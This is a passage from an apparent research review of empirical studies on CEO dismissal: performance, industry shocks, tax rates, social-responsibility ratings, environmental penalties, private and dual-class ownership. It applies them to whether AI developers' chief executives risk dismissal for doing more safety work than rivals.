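Fee and colleagues found that poor results relative to the industry raised the chance of a departure under every definition they tried. When they sorted companies into fifths by industry-adjusted share return, total turnover was almost twice as high in the worst fifth as in the best.

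Most poor performers keep their jobs. Jenter and Lewellen report that earlier studies found the yearly probability of forced turnover to be only 2 to 6 percentage points higher in the worst-performing tenth of companies than in the best. Jenter and Kanaan (2014), in *Internet Appendix for "CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation"*, examined share returns before 791 forced turnovers and found that most followed poor performance. In 659 of them (83%), the company's shares had returned less over the previous year than its industry's return would predict, while in the other 132 they had returned more.

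Counts of forced turnover also miss many departures that poor results caused. Jenter and Lewellen estimate that performance accounts for 38% to 55% of all departures, depending on the estimation method. The rate of supposedly voluntary departures rises from 6.8% a year among the top 5% of performers to 13.7% among the bottom 5%, so about half of these departures at the worst companies would probably not have happened if results had been good.

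The two counts differ most for executives who have been in office a long time:

| Time in office | Forced turnover per year | Performance-induced turnover per year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| Years 7–8 | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Year 17 onwards | 1.0% | 5.3% |

When only departures classified as forced are counted, long-serving executives appear to be almost never dismissed. Jenter and Lewellen argue that much of the decline in forced departures with tenure comes from coding rules that treat older executives' departures as retirements. If they are right, long tenure alone would give the founder of an AI developer little protection, although voting control might give a lot.

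Boards seem to consider only the last three or four years, since older results had no effect on performance-induced turnover. This contradicts the simplest learning model, which assumes that an executive's ability never changes, so a board should give first-year results as much weight as last year's. Jenter and Lewellen suggest that ability, or the fit between executive and company, may change over time. If boards of AI developers behave similarly, poor results caused by extra safety work will count against a chief executive for several years, and older successes won't offset them.

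Jenter and Lewellen also studied turnover around corporate misconduct, activist investors' campaigns and large investors' decisions to sell. Performance-induced turnover rose sharply around these events, but other turnover did not. After such an event, executives lost their jobs over smaller falls in results. A serious safety incident might have the same effect, leading a board to dismiss a struggling chief executive but keep a successful one.

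Allegations about an executive's own conduct account for far fewer departures. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 17 departures in the first nine months of 2026 to allegations of professional misconduct, compared with 5 in all of 2025 and 8 in 2024 (Ewen, 2026, *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024*).

The link between results and turnover also varies from year to year. *CEO Succession Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Tonello, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) reported that shareholder return was playing a larger role in succession. In 2024, 18% of S&P 500 companies in the bottom quarter by shareholder return changed chief executive, compared with 7% of the rest. In 2025 the figures were 14% and 12%, according to *Why CEO Turnover Is Rising in 2025* (OAIMA, 2025), a trade association's summary. Both years' figures include planned retirements,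 and the Conference Board says boards brought some planned successions forward in 2025. The narrower gap is therefore weak evidence that boards have become more tolerant of poor results.

### Whether boards forgive an industry-wide slump

In the published version of their study (2015), Jenter and Kanaan tested whether boards filter out common shocks. They used 2,490 voluntary and 875 forced departures at 3,042 companies between 1993 and 2009.

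Jenter and Kanaan first estimated how a company's share return usually moves with its industry's. For companies with less than 1% of their industry's market value, for example, the predicted return was 5% plus 0.892 times the industry's return. If such a company's shares fall 20% in a year when its industry's fall 15%, the predicted return is −8.4%, and the remaining −11.6% is specific to the company. They then estimated how each component affects the rate of forced turnover. Boards that fully filter out industry performance would react only to the company-specific component.

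Boards reacted to both the company-specific and the industry components of performance. A fall in industry performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubled the probability of forced turnover. Judging by the coefficients in the appendix, boards filtered out less than half of the industry's influence in most versions of the test. In one version, a company-specific loss of 10 percentage points raised the rate of forced turnover by about 29%, while an industry loss of the same size raised it by about 17%. When Jenter and Kanaan measured performance by operating profit relative to assets, the industry component counted roughly as much as the company's own.

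A good year for the industry helps many executives who trail their peers avoid dismissal, but makes little difference to those who are ahead.

Boards may be blaming executives for bad luck, but Jenter and Kanaan also considered reasons why the pattern could be sensible. An executive's decisions may have caused some of the rivals' losses, as in a price war, but the effect remained large among companies too small to have much influence on their industry. Hard times may also reveal weaknesses that good times conceal. If so, boards should react most strongly to new chief executives, about whom they know least, but Jenter and Kanaan found no sign of this. Investors did not seem to regard dismissals in slumps as worse decisions than dismissals in booms. Average share returns over the three days around the announcements were between −1.6% and −2.9%, with no significant difference between good and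 bad times for the industry.

Fee and colleagues dispute that the industry effect exists. In their sample of 60,816 company-years, chief executives left about as often in thriving industries as in struggling ones. They tried different definitions of dismissal and measures of performance, and found a convincing industry effect only by selecting particular combinations.

Part of their objection is that reporters who see a collapsing share price may be more likely to write that the board forced the executive out, whether or not it did. A dataset that relies on press reports would then show more forced turnover in slumps even if boards behaved no differently.

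Fee and colleagues also object to giving extreme returns too much weight. A share price that triples gains 200%, but it loses only 67% if it then falls back to where it started. In raw returns, the rise is three times as large as the fall, so a few spectacular winners can strongly influence the estimates. Fee and colleagues prefer logarithms, which make the two moves equal and opposite, and check the results with percentile ranks. In *Luck and CEO Turnover*, a summary on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, they trace the industry effect to the use of press reports to classify departures, to performance measures that give extremes too much weight, and to particular nonlinear models.

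They prefer to count a departure as involuntary unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Of the chief executives who left before the age of 60, only 5.46% later became one of the top four executives at another listed company, and their median estimated pay there was 76% of what they would have earned in the old job. Executives whose departures the press did not describe as forced were no more likely to find such a job than those it reported as ousted.

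Such a broad definition could hide a real effect, since ordinary retirements probably don't depend on how the industry is doing. But suppose boards force a quarter of all departures, and forced departures are twice as common in slumps as in booms, while other departures stay the same. Total turnover would be almost a fifth higher in slumps, and a sample of 6,787 departures should be large enough to detect that. Fee and colleagues found no such difference, even when they counted only overtly forced departures.

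Jenter and Kanaan's result held up in many of their own checks, including separate estimates of how closely each industry or company follows the benchmark. But these checks kept the original coding of dismissals, so they do not resolve the complaint about the press. The evidence that boards punish a company's own poor results is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they punish bad luck.

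Jayaraman, Milbourn and colleagues (2021) argue in *Product market peers and relative performance evaluation* that earlier studies got inconsistent results because their peer groups were crude. An industry category can group companies that barely compete. The researchers instead used peers with similar products, and studied both pay and forced turnover. On average, boards disregarded part of the common shock to share returns when judging chief executives. They disregarded more of it when the company had more peers, and all of it when the number of peers was large.

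Succession planning may also improve the comparison. *Changing of the Guards*, a study of such planning, reports that companies with succession plans rely mainly on company-specific information when they dismiss a chief executive. This is only a correlation, and well-run boards may be better at both planning and judging chief executives.

### An industry with fewer than a dozen close rivals

Suppose a new regulation delays every AI developer's releases by six months and they all lose revenue. If Fee and colleagues are right, the delay doesn't raise any chief executive's risk of dismissal. Jenter and Kanaan's results imply that it raises the risk for those whose companies were already behind. Jayaraman and colleagues' findings imply that boards would blame their chief executives for part of the loss, because each developer has too few peers for its board to filter out the shared loss completely.

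The formula for filtering in a small peer group gives a rough idea of how large that part could be. In Jenter and Kanaan's sample of small companies, industry returns explained about 17% of the variation in company returns. If common shocks matter as much among AI developers, a rational board comparing its company with a hundred peers would use a sensitivity of 0.95. With ten peers it would use 0.67, and with five only 0.51, so it would still hold the chief executive responsible for about half of a shared setback.

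AI developers probably have more in common than companies in a broad industry category, because they depend on the same chip suppliers and face much the same regulators. If common shocks explained half of the variation in their results, the sensitivity for five peers would rise to 0.83. AI developers are also prominent, which may make it easy for boards to compare their own company with its rivals. In the 2006 version of their study, Jenter and Kanaan found that boards filtered out the performance of an industry's largest companies better than that of the industry as a whole.

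On the other hand, their test on small companies is no guide here, because a leading AI developer can affect its rivals' results.

Whether developers could slow down together depends partly on how fully boards filter out industry-wide shocks when judging a chief executive's performance. If boards filter them out completely, no chief executive loses their job over a joint delay. If they do so only partially, a chief executive who is already behind has a reason to oppose the delay.

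A chief executive who slows down alone can still face a higher risk of dismissal under these findings. If extra testing lowered a developer's share return by 10 percentage points relative to its rivals, Jenter and Kanaan's estimate implies that a 4% yearly risk of forced turnover would rise to just over 5%. That is a modest deterrent on its own, although the executive may also lose pay. The estimate comes from listed companies, whose boards see a share price every day, and the boards of private developers may react more strongly to revenue or to a rival's better model. It also measures punishment for the financial loss, so an executive who improves safety practice without hurting results would face no penalty of this kind.

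Stronger competition could raise the risk of dismissal. *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover* examines industries in which large tariff cuts exposed companies to more competition. After the cuts, boards were more likely to force out chief executives, and these decisions depended more on performance. An AI developer's board might likewise be quicker to dismiss its chief executive as rivals catch up, which is also when careful testing loses the company the most market share.

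### Why boards dismiss so rarely

Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, fitted a learning model with a replacement cost to the actual rate of forced turnover. He found that the average board behaves as if replacing its chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million.

Taylor attributes most of this cost to entrenchment, which covers costs that directors feel but shareholders do not, such as losing a friendship with the chief executive. His model predicts that shareholder value would rise by 3%, other things being equal, if boards ignored the perceived cost. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) gives larger averages from the same research, with $1 billion per firing for entrenchment and $300 million for direct costs such as severance.

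Taylor's estimate of entrenchment depends on the number of dismissals counted. If boards remove more executives than the count records, a smaller cost would explain their behaviour. Jenter and Lewellen find that poor results cause about twice as many departures as are usually classified as forced, which is a reason to think that Taylor overestimates entrenchment. They cannot tell how many of the extra departures boards initiated, so the size of any overestimate is unknown.

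Chief executives who own more than 5% of their company's shares are better protected from dismissal. In Jenter and Kanaan's appendix, their rate of forced turnover is less than half that of other executives with similar results. Dismissing a founder could also harm shareholders if staff left too, so a board might keep a chief executive whose safety practice worries it and still be acting in the shareholders' interest.

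Directors can also harm their own careers by forcing out a chief executive. Shareholders who disapprove of a director can withhold their votes at re-election. Felix von Meyerinck, Jonas Romer and Markus Schmid followed directors at US companies in the S&P 1500 index after forced turnovers, Board Agenda reported in January 2025. Withheld votes rose by nearly 20% on average for directors involved in a forced turnover, and the effect lasted three years. If this is a relative increase, a director who would otherwise have lost 5% of the votes loses about 6%, which rarely threatens a seat.

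The longer-term effects look more serious. Directors involved in dismissing a chief executive were more likely to stop serving on boards. Those who continued typically lost seats within five years, mainly at the company that made the dismissal, and any new seats tended to be at smaller, less prestigious companies. Some of this may be punishment for the bad results that led to the dismissal, or for having hired the wrong person, and these are hard to separate from the effect of the dismissal itself.

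Shareholders punished boards for a dismissal only when the board had monitored the chief executive badly, had merely reacted to trouble, or had removed the executive during the most productive phase of their tenure. Von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid found no dismissals that improved a director's reputation.

A board that removes a chief executive over safety could be criticised for reacting late to poor monitoring if it waits for an accident, or for dismissing someone who appears to be at their most productive if it acts earlier, while the developer is growing quickly. Withheld votes would have little force against directors appointed by OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust, but those directors would still have to consider what other companies' boards think of them.

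## Statistical studies: dismissal after departing from what peers do

Boards may also penalise a chief executive for their conduct, whatever the company's results. An executive who doubles a model's testing time could lose their job even if revenue holds up. Researchers have looked for such penalties by studying companies' tax payments, social programmes and pollution, where they can compare hundreds or thousands of companies.

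A correlation between unusual conduct and dismissal has three possible explanations. The board may object to the conduct itself, because it costs money or embarrasses the company. The board may instead see the conduct as a sign that the executive manages badly in general. Or another event, such as a failed acquisition, may have caused both the unusual conduct and the dismissal.

The best way for the head of an AI developer to avoid dismissal depends on which explanation is right. If boards object to unusual safety practice, matching rivals is safest. If they see it as bad management, a convincing explanation might work just as well. If something else causes both the unusual practice and the dismissal, matching rivals won't help.

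### Tax rates above and below the peer norm

Chyz and Gaertner (2018), in *Can Paying Too Much or Too Little Tax Contribute to Forced CEO Turnover?*, came closest to testing the question here, because they looked at whether CEOs are penalized when their firms pay either more or less tax than peers. Tax is also a reasonable stand-in for safety spending, because both lower profit, outsiders get much of the benefit, and management has some choice over the amount.

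Chyz and Gaertner sampled 5,108 US public companies from 1993 to 2006. For each company and year, they divided total tax for that year and the two before it by total income for the same three years. A company that paid $20 million, $25 million and $45 million in tax on income of $100 million a year would have a rate of 30%. They then compared each rate with those of companies of similar size in the same industry, and sorted about 30,000 company-years into fifths by the difference. On average, rates in the lowest fifth were about 20 percentage points below those of peers, and rates in the highest fifth were about 20 points above.

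Boards forced out 1,459 chief executives in these years. According to the American Accounting Association's *CEOs are at risk not only if their firms pay a lot* (2017), forced turnover was about 20% higher in the highest-taxed fifth of firms than in the middle three fifths, and about 15% higher in the lowest-taxed fifth. These estimates allow for other factors that affect forced turnover.

Both effects are small in absolute terms. The sample's overall rate of forced turnover was about 4.9% a year, which implies roughly 4.5% for companies in the middle, 5.5% for the highest-taxed and 5.2% for the lowest-taxed. Jenter and Kanaan's estimates imply that a company-specific loss of about 7 percentage points in share return would raise the risk of dismissal as much as moving from the middle to the highest-taxed group.

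The penalty for high taxes appeared throughout the period, but the one for low taxes appeared only after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US corporate regulation after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Boards seem to have penalised low taxes only once outside scrutiny gave them a reason to. If boards treat safety spending as they treated tax, the earlier example of three companies suggests that comparison among developers would lower spending while scrutiny is weak, but only narrow the differences in spending once scrutiny is strong.

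The strength of this analogy depends on why the executives lost their jobs. When a company's tax rate is well above its peers', all three explanations are plausible. If peers pay 35% and the company pays 55%, it keeps $45 of every $100 in pre-tax profit and they keep $65, so the board may just be reacting to lower after-tax profit. Controls for financial performance reduce this problem but rarely remove it.

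Directors may also take a high tax rate as a sign that the chief executive is not paying enough attention to tax, Gaertner writes for the Wisconsin School of Business. Gaertner gives the example of Richard Thoman, whom Xerox ousted within six months of an October 1999 newspaper article about the company's troubles. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that mismanagement under Thoman had raised the company's effective tax rate by 7%. The higher tax rate seems to have been one symptom of a wider failure at Xerox.

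Tax rates can also rise because of an event that would get an executive fired anyway. Suppose a company earns $100 million, owes $35 million in tax and then writes off $40 million on a failed acquisition, which it cannot deduct from its taxable income. Its reported profit falls to $60 million, and its tax rate jumps from 35% to 58%. The board may fire the chief executive over the acquisition without considering the tax rate.

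The low end is better evidence that boards object to conduct. A company that pays less tax keeps more profit, so weak after-tax results cannot easily explain the dismissals, and the change after 2002 is consistent with boards worrying about regulators and reputation. But Gaertner points out that tax-avoidance schemes helped make several of the era's big frauds possible. Some boards may have dismissed executives over dubious accounting that also produced a low tax rate.

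Chyz and Gaertner also found no relation between tax rates and unforced departures, such as deaths and planned retirements. That makes it less likely that companies with high or low tax rates have more turnover of every kind, but it doesn't rule out a failed acquisition or an accounting scandal as the cause, since those lead to dismissals rather than unforced departures. Successors moved tax rates closer to those of peers, as one would expect if boards wanted the rate corrected. Part of that movement would probably have happened anyway, because a figure that is extreme in one period tends to be less extreme in the next. A stricter test would compare these companies with ones that had equally extreme tax rates but kept their chief executives.

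Other research casts some doubt on the low-tax penalty. Gallemore, Maydew and Thornock (2014), in *The reputational costs of tax avoidance*, found little evidence that companies accused of using tax shelters, or their top executives, suffered significant harm to their reputations. The companies went on avoiding tax as before, and their share prices recovered within a few weeks. However, the study covered only 113 companies, so it could have missed an effect as small as the one Chyz and Gaertner report. At a forced turnover rate of 4.9%, five or six of these companies would be expected to dismiss their chief executive each year, and a 15% increase would add less than one dismissal.

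In *A Study of Chief Executive Officer (CEO) Turnover in China*, Chang (2023) found that forced turnover at companies listed in mainland China between 2010 and 2018 was more common where tax rates were low. The relation was stronger at state-owned companies, which Chang attributes to greater social pressure on them. A simpler reason might be that the state both collects the tax and appoints the chief executive. If so, whether boards punish executives for doing more or less than their peers depends on whether the people who choose the executive pay for the practice or benefit from it. At an AI developer, directors appointed by investors may therefore judge heavy safety spending differently from directors appointed by a non-profit or a trust.

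### Social responsibility in good years and bad

Much of what an AI developer does about safety is voluntary, unlike paying tax. Corporate social responsibility is a closer comparison in this respect. It covers what a company does for its employees, its community or the environment beyond its ordinary business, and directors disagree about whether it is profitable.

Hubbard, Christensen and Graffin (2017), in *Higher Highs and Lower Lows*, studied 98 dismissals at 441 large US companies between 2003 and 2008. They used ratings by KLD, a research firm that counted each company's strengths and weaknesses, because outsiders generally cannot see how much a company spends on social responsibility. They subtracted weaknesses from strengths in five areas: employees, community, diversity, environment and products. In their comparison, a low-rated company had about three more weaknesses than strengths,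 and a high-rated one had between three and four more strengths than weaknesses.

They controlled for the company's size, its research and capital spending relative to sales, and its market value relative to book value. Other controls covered the executive's pay, tenure and position as board chair, and the ownership of the company's shares. They measured everything a year before the outcome. Their model gives these yearly probabilities of dismissal:

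| Share return compared with the industry | Low social rating | High social rating |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor (about 59 points below) | 4.8% | 14.7% |
| Poor (about 31 points below) | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| Good (about 26 points above) | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Very good (about 54 points above) | 2.6% | 0.5% |

A high rating roughly tripled the risk of dismissal after a terrible year and cut it by about four-fifths after an excellent one. The rating had no clear effect by itself. Judging by the coefficients, it makes no difference to the risk when a company trails its industry by about 3 percentage points, which was close to the sample average.

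The most striking numbers in the table are somewhat doubtful, because they come from a curve that Hubbard and colleagues fitted to all the data and then read off at the extremes, where there are few companies. If returns are roughly normally distributed, only about 50 of the 2,298 company-years had results worse than those in the first row, and few of those companies would also have had high ratings.

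A simple count gives much smaller differences. Among companies with below-median returns, boards dismissed 6.6% of chief executives a year where ratings were high and 5.2% where they were low. Among companies with above-median returns, the rates were 2.5% where ratings were high and 2.8% where they were low. If each of the four groups made up a quarter of the sample, the gap amounts to about eight dismissals among companies with below-median returns and about two among the rest.

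Hubbard and colleagues think that boards interpret social spending in light of the company's results. If the company does well, the executive appears able to satisfy shareholders and everyone else, but if it does badly, the spending suggests that the executive had the wrong priorities. This explanation fits the data better than a general objection to social responsibility, which would have raised the risk of dismissal in good years too.

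The results may also arise because companies with high social ratings have more watchful owners, who dismiss executives after poor results regardless of social spending. Hubbard and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between companies, and the pattern remained. This comparison would not remove the effect of a new, more demanding investor who pushes for both social spending and dismissals after poor results. The researchers also used the politics of a company's home state to predict its social rating and got a similar result, but that method assumes that local politics affect dismissals only through social responsibility, which is hard to check.

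It is less clear whether boards were comparing their companies with peers. Hubbard and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings measured relative to the industry and got almost the same result as with the original ratings. The evidence is therefore consistent with boards either benchmarking their companies' programmes or looking at those programmes alone.

The same regressions also include research spending, which is more similar to safety spending. Companies that spent a larger share of their sales on research did not dismiss executives at a clearly different rate, even when compared with others in the same industry. But Hubbard and colleagues included research spending only as a control, and they tested for a straight-line relation. If boards punished both unusually high and unusually low spending, the two effects could cancel out.

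Applied to AI developers, the main result suggests that a chief executive who does more about safety than rivals has a secure job while the company is ahead but risks dismissal when it falls behind. An executive who expects a bad year would therefore have a reason to cut safety work in advance. The table also suggests a reason to keep safety spending low in general, because an executive with equal chances of a good and a poor year would face an average dismissal risk of 4.5% with a high rating and 3.6% with a low one. Doing little about safety also makes the executive's job depend less on results, which a cautious person may value.

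But this downward pressure is weak, since the rating itself had no significant effect on dismissal. Charitable giving is also only loosely analogous to safety spending. Few people would expect a lack of charitable giving to destroy a company, but an AI developer's directors might fear that weak security would destroy theirs. How they judged safety spending after a bad year would then depend on whether they saw it as generosity or as protection.

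### Dismissal after harm to outsiders

Chief executives who do less than their peers may face no consequences until something goes wrong. Lel (2025), in *Toxic Chief Executive Officers; Environmental, Social, and Governance Institutional Investors as Watchdogs*, studied executives whose companies the US Environmental Protection Agency had punished. Terry College of Business' *Toxic CEOs* reports that, in cases from 2002 to 2020, boards were 21.8% more likely to fire them in the year after a civil or criminal penalty. If that is a relative increase, it raises a 4% risk of dismissal to about 4.9%, which is similar to the effect of an unusual tax rate. The executives were also less likely to become chief executives or directors elsewhere afterwards.

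The effects appeared mostly in recent years and at companies with significant socially responsible investors. This suggests some boards objected to the pollution itself, or to their investors' reaction to it, because a penalty that mattered only as a sign of sloppy management should have concerned every kind of investor. Still, a common cause remains possible, since a company short of cash might both neglect its equipment and dismiss its chief executive.

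Boards respond to bad publicity as well as official penalties. Burke (2021), in *Do Boards Take Environmental, Social, and Governance Issues Seriously?*, found that US boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive after negative press coverage of the company's environmental, social or governance practices, particularly in prominent outlets. Burke found only six dismissals in which the chief executive may have been personally responsible, for instance through sexual harassment, and the result held when those cases were excluded. *ESG and CEO turnover around the world* reports a similar pattern internationally when coverage reached extreme levels, including after incidents that did not lower the share price. In those cases, boards were probably protecting the company's reputation, or their own, rather than reacting to shareholder losses.

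Press coverage is an imperfect measure of conduct, because reporters may look harder for scandals at companies whose chief executives are already in trouble. Selmani Herab (2025), in *The Role of Non-Governmental Organisations in Corporate Governance*, links campaigns by non-profit groups to forced turnover and larger protest votes by shareholders, but campaigners presumably also prefer targets that look vulnerable.

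Burke also found that companies that had publicly committed to overseeing these issues were more likely to dismiss the chief executive after bad coverage. An AI developer with a detailed safety framework may similarly hold its chief executive to a higher standard, which helps make the framework credible but also gives executives a reason to promise less. In manufacturing, however, more negative coverage was associated with fewer dismissals. Burke suggests that these companies care most about profit and that the problems may arise because they spend too little on prevention. The board of an AI developer in a hurry to grow could behave the same way.

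Penalising chief executives for publicised failures is also different from penalising them for falling below the peer norm. If two developers test equally little and only one has an accident, only that developer's chief executive risks dismissal. The other chief executive learns that both weak testing and publicity are dangerous. Since incident reporting is part of safety practice, a board that reacts to publicity can weaken that practice by making its chief executive less willing to report incidents.

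Part of the association may arise because the threat of dismissal affects executives' conduct. Cornelli, Erdem and Zakrajšek (2024), in *CEO turnover risk and firm environmental performance*, found that companies whose chief executives faced a higher risk of forced turnover ranked lower on environmental measures, especially innovation. Linking pay to environmental and social goals offset this only marginally. Boards may be punishing poor environmental performance, but executives who fear for their jobs may also cut projects whose benefits would come only after they leave. An AI developer's board that threatens to dismiss its chief executive over slow growth could therefore weaken safety practice without mentioning safety.

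### Eight developers over ten years

Repeating any of these studies on AI developers would be hopeless. Suppose there are eight developers and each has a 2.5% chance a year of forcing out its chief executive, a figure within the range for listed companies. Ten years give 80 company-years, and

8 × 10 × 0.025 = 2

forced turnovers. Chyz and Gaertner had 1,459, and Hubbard and colleagues had 98. There is even a 13% chance that the ten years would contain none at all.

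Waiting longer does not help much. Suppose four of the developers always depart from the peer norm, and that this raises their chief executives' annual risk of dismissal by 20%, from 2.5% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a study would need about 16,800 company-years in each group, or about 4,200 years of data. If departing from the norm tripled the risk to 7.5%, the study would still need more than 70 years of data.

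Two dismissals would also be weak evidence, even if both happened at developers with unusual safety practice. If four of the eight developers count as unusual, that would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Anyone who defined "unusual" after seeing the dismissals could make the coincidence look even more impressive.

The comparison with peers would also be unreliable. In a large industry, one company's tax rate hardly affects the norm, but among eight AI developers, a large change at one would shift the norm for all the others. If one developer raised safety spending from 4% to 11% of its budget, the average of each rival's seven peers would rise by one percentage point, and a rival's chief executive could fall below the norm without having cut safety spending.

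Safety spending, unlike a tax rate, has no agreed definition based on audited figures. Suppose a developer with a $10 billion budget spends $200 million on a dedicated safety team, $300 million on security and $500 million on computing power for tests. Its safety spending is 2% of its budget if only the team counts, 5% if security is added, and 10% if the computing power is included as well. The chief executive might look reckless under one definition and extravagant under another, so an executive could move closer to the peer norm by changing the definition.

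## Statistical studies: ownership, disclosure and dismissal

Nearly all the estimates so far come from listed companies, most of them with scattered shareholders and a hired chief executive. Several AI developers are private, and founders run some of them. How a board reacts to bad results, or to unusual safety practice, may depend on who owns the shares and who holds the votes.

### Owners, founders and private companies

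Denis, Denis and Sarin (1997), in *Ownership structure and top executive turnover*, found that among companies with similar share returns, top executives were less likely to leave where officers and directors owned more of the company, and more likely to leave where an outsider held a large block of shares. Larger managerial holdings also weakened the link between share returns and departures. This agrees with Jenter and Kanaan's finding that owning more than 5% of the shares roughly halves a chief executive's risk of being forced out.

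Private companies react less to results too. *CEO Turnover–Performance Sensitivity in Private Firms* (Gao, Harford and Li, 2017) compared listed and large private US companies between 2001 and 2011. Listed companies changed chief executive 3,815 times in 39,601 company-years, or 9.6% a year, and large private companies did so 490 times in 6,164 company-years, or 7.9%. The gap widened to about 3 percentage points after adjusting for size, debt, performance and other differences.

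The main measure of performance was return on assets (profit relative to the company's assets), added up over two years. When it fell by 9 percentage points, from the sample's median to its 25th percentile, the yearly chance of a change rose by 1.5 points at listed companies and by 0.9 points at private ones.

Forced turnover was about equally common in both groups, at 3.0% a year for listed companies and 3.2% for private ones, calculated from the counts in Gao and colleagues. The overall gap in turnover therefore comes from departures classed as voluntary. Gao and colleagues suspect that listed companies describe dismissals more gently. But both forced and voluntary departures were more closely linked to bad results at listed companies.

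An earlier comparison of 351 private and 766 listed companies from a 1994 *Forbes* list found no such difference. Gao and colleagues used a larger sample, other measures of performance and a period almost entirely after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Evidence from companies that change status supports Gao and colleagues' result. In *CEO Turnover in LBOs*, Cornelli and Karakaş (2022) found that when private equity funds take a listed company private, chief executive turnover falls and depends less on performance. Turnover fell further where the funds were more involved in the board, yet operating performance improved. They conclude that owners with inside information can judge an executive over a longer period.

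Impatient investors may explain part of the gap. Gao and colleagues split the listed companies by how much of their stock short-term institutional investors held. In the top quarter, a fall in return on assets raised chief executive turnover about twice as much as in the bottom quarter. Performance improved more after a change of chief executive at private companies than at listed ones, which is some evidence that listed companies replace them too quickly.

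Private boards may also judge chief executives on different criteria from public boards. Gao and colleagues cite research on private companies in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, where directors' subjective evaluations mattered much more than the accounts when they decided whether to fire a chief executive. A private AI developer's directors could likewise act on careless safety practice that doesn't show up in the accounts. They could also keep a chief executive whose caution has reduced revenue, if they understand why.

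Founders get extra protection, but only against some kinds of bad news. The table adds up coefficients from Gao and colleagues to show how much a 9-point fall in return on assets raises the yearly chance of turnover:

| Chief executive | Private company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, small shareholding | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Founder, small shareholding | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
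| Founder, large shareholding | no increase | 0.3 points |

These figures are rough because the study did not estimate each combination separately. Founder status had no clear effect on turnover beyond weakening its link to profits. A large shareholding cut the yearly chance of leaving by about 8 percentage points.

But neither founder status nor a large shareholding clearly weakened the reaction to slow sales growth. That matters for AI developers, whose boards probably watch revenue more closely than return on assets. A 17-point shortfall in two-year sales growth raised turnover by about 0.6 points at listed companies and 0.1 at private ones, again calculated by adding up the coefficients. Delaying a release can easily reduce a fast-growing company's sales growth by that much.

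The private companies in this sample were mostly established businesses rather than start-ups, so they differ from AI developers. Gao and colleagues also left out the years around a company's stock market listing, because new management often arrives then. Their comparison therefore describes companies before and after a listing better than it describes the transition itself.

### Unequal voting shares

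A founder can sell most of a company and keep most of the votes if the company has two classes of shares. Public investors typically get one vote per share, while founders and other insiders get ten. A founder who owns 20% of the shares, all with ten votes each, has 71% of the votes if everyone else holds one-vote shares.

Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, studied 3,290 companies that listed in the United States between 2000 and 2025. The proportion of new listings with dual-class shares rose from about 10% to about 35%. The usual worry about this structure is that nobody can remove the founder after the company lists.

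Among founders who had already stepped down as chief executive, those at dual-class companies had lasted an average of 5.2 years after the listing, slightly less than the 5.4 years at single-class companies. But more of the dual-class companies had listed recently, so this average leaves out their longest-serving founders, who were still in office. Among companies still in the sample seven years after listing, Adams and Ferreira put the chance that a founder was still chief executive at 75% with two classes of shares and 67% with one. This comparison leaves out companies that failed or were acquired.

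*CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) handles these problems better. It matches each of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies that listed between 2002 and 2020 with two similar single-class companies. It follows all 237 until July 2025, using a method that allows for executives who are still in office.

The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after listing at dual-class companies and 4.4 years at single-class ones. Takeovers caused the difference. A sale or similar transaction ended the chief executive's tenure at 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the single-class ones. The board replaced the chief executive, or the chief executive resigned, at 38% of the dual-class companies and 39% of the single-class ones. Using Jenter and Lewellen's method, Aran and colleagues attribute 66% of all turnover at the dual-class companies and 59% at the single-class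 ones to poor performance, a difference that could be due to chance.

Oddly, extra votes protect founders from buyers but not from their own boards. This may be because a founder who sells the company loses the votes along with the job, while one who steps down keeps them and can often become chair. Logan Green of Lyft stepped down and became chair four years after the company listed. At the listing, he and his co-founder together held about 48% of the votes.

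Some evidence suggests that dual-class boards still wait longer to act. Share prices tended to rise when dual-class companies replaced a chief executive without a sale, and to fall slightly or stay flat when single-class companies did. Dual-class boards may have made a change only when they expected a large gain, though the difference in share price reactions is only marginally significant.

There is also a theoretical reason why unequal votes might not keep founders in place for good. Adams and Ferreira describe models in which a controlling holder knows more than a bidder about what the shares are worth, and so holds out for a higher price. If a small block of high-vote shares carries control, the bidder has to buy fewer shares and the deal is easier to strike. But this helps only if the founder is willing to sell at some price, and the lower rate of takeovers in the matched sample suggests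 that many founders are not.

The biggest gap in this evidence concerns founders with outright control. In the matched sample, dual-class chief executives held 26% of the votes on average, and their companies' venture capital investors together held 37%. Only 11 of the 79 chief executives had a majority. Aran and colleagues found no sign that greater voting power weakened the link between results and turnover, but if those 11 left at the average rate of 38%, the finding would rest on about four departures among majority holders. That is too few to conclude much about founders such as Mark Zuckerberg, who has kept voting control of Meta since it listed in 2012 and is still its chief executive.

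### Protecting the board or protecting the chief executive

Weak shareholders do not necessarily make decisions about dismissal worse. In *Governance and CEO Turnover*, Fisman, Khurana and colleagues (2014) argue that people tend to confuse a chief executive's power over the board with the board's freedom to ignore shareholders. The first protects bad executives. The second protects bad executives if shareholders judge well, but protects good, unlucky ones if shareholders judge badly.

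In their model, directors know how good the chief executive is, while shareholders see only the company's results and mistake luck for ability. Directors pay a personal cost *C* for firing the executive and a cost *S* for defying the shareholders. If an average replacement has an ability of zero, the board fires an executive whose ability is below

−*C* + *S* when shareholders want a dismissal

−*C* − *S* when they don't.

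Suppose *C* is 4 and luck adds or subtracts 10 points. A board that can ignore shareholders has an *S* of zero and fires anyone whose ability is below −4. If *S* is 3 instead, an executive with an ability of −2 and bad luck shows a result of −12. Unhappy shareholders raise the firing line to −1, and the board fires the executive. Another executive, with an ability of −6 and good luck, shows a result of +4. Happy shareholders lower the line to −7, so the board keeps this executive despite their lower ability.

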